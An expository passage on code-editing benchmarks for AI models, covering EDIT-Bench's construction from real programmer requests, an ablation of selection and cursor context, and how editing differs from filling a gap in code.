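The experiment also gives an idea of how much delay programmers tolerate. The extension waited half a second before requesting suggestions, and the median response time was 1.07 seconds after the researchers began favouring faster pairs of models. Programmers accepted fewer suggestions when they waited longer. There is no comparable figure for inline chat, but someone who has just typed a request expects to wait for an answer, so an extra second probably matters less.

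### EDIT-Bench and requests from real programmers

Some of the same researchers later added an editing feature that lets the programmer highlight code and type a request. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the requests they collected into a test, *EDIT-Bench*.

They started with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted. They kept Python and JavaScript, removed near-duplicates and trivial or stylistic requests, and managed to write unit tests for 109 problems. Translating these into other languages brought the total to 540. (The paper names the fifth language as Polish in one place and Portuguese in another.)

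Each problem includes the file, the request, the cursor position, and any highlighted code. The requests are much messier than those in C3-Bench. One is "do not use R style, use python style", and others are error messages pasted without explanation. A few restrict the method, but most ask for a feature or a fix.

The test was hard for models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of 40 models, with a pass@1 of 64.8%, and no other model scored above 60% in the main test. The harder half of the problems had much shorter requests and slightly longer selections than the benchmark as a whole, so part of the difficulty is working out what the programmer meant.

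Chat rankings barely predicted these results. Across 30 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding section was 0.11. Chi and colleagues give a p-value of 0.01, which would make the correlation statistically significant, but a correlation that small among 30 models has a p-value of about 0.56.

### Leaving out the selection and the cursor

Chi and colleagues tested how much the context matters by giving seven models the request and the file, then adding the highlighted code, and then adding the cursor position.

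| Model | File only | With selection | With selection and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| **Average** | 55.8% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

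The highlighted code raised the average score by less than one point, though Chi and colleagues call it "crucial to performance". The differences for individual models are also hard to interpret. Claude's 2.4-point gain is 13 of 540 tasks, which could come from as few as three original problems because most problems appear in five languages.

Besides differing in context, the prompts with a selection add an instruction to change only the highlighted section, which could lower the score. For example, one user asked for a chatbot's code to "work with streaming responses". If such a change needs a new import at the top of the file, a model that follows the instruction can't add it.

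The tests don't check whether models obeyed the instruction to leave code outside the selection alone. Every model had to write out the whole file, so a program could easily compare the lines outside the selection with the originals. This would show how often a model passed the tests only by changing code it had been told not to touch.

Cursor position may have helped so little because the prompt gives it as a line and column number, so the model has to count lines to find the place. A FIM input splits the file at the cursor, so no counting is needed. Putting a marker in the code would be a fairer test of whether the position itself is useful.

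The cursor position should matter most when the programmer hasn't selected anything. In one problem, the whole request is the word "remove". Chi and colleagues argue that the user can't have wanted to delete code, because nothing was selected. The file contains broken versions of `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`, and the right answer is to fix them. The paper reports only overall scores, not separate scores for problems without a selection, so it doesn't show whether models use the cursor when they need it.

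The test also handles output differently from a typical editing tool. The median selection was 138 tokens, while a full file was usually closer to 4,500, so writing out the whole file takes roughly 30 times as much output as rewriting the selection and would be very slow in an editor. The extension that collected the requests asked only for the rewritten selection, so a model's benchmark score may not reflect how well it handles the selection's boundaries in practice.

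### Changing a loop and filling an empty gap

*SAFEdit* (2026) treats editing existing code as a fundamentally different task from writing new code. The difference also matters when both tasks happen at the same place in a file. Suppose the deposit function already has a for loop, and the programmer selects it and asks for a while loop:

```python
    for amount in amounts:
        if amount >= 0:
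            entries.append(amount)
```

When a request to "use a while loop" applies to selected code, that code shows what the new loop has to do, and the request specifies only how. The model's input also includes the names, the indentation and where the selection ends. In an empty gap, the same request doesn't indicate that the loop involves negative numbers, so the model has to infer the loop's purpose from the function's name and the surrounding code.

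Instructions also play a different role in editing than in filling a gap. A model editing code has no reason to replace a working for loop unless it is told to, so the instruction should have a large effect on the result. A model filling a gap has to write something even without an instruction, and sometimes its usual code already satisfies the constraint. A larger gain from instructions in editing would therefore not prove that the model follows them more closely there.

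Editing also adds ways to fail. The model might leave the loop as it was, or change it correctly but also tidy the fee line below. The unit tests for `net_deposits` would miss the first failure, and they would miss the second if the tidied line still worked.

Requests to add a feature make up 43% of the problems in EDIT-Bench and are the ones that most resemble filling a gap. Models passed 39.6% of these on average, compared with 52.2% of bug fixes. A model adding a feature may have little more than the request to work from, whereas broken code shows it roughly what the programmer was trying to write.
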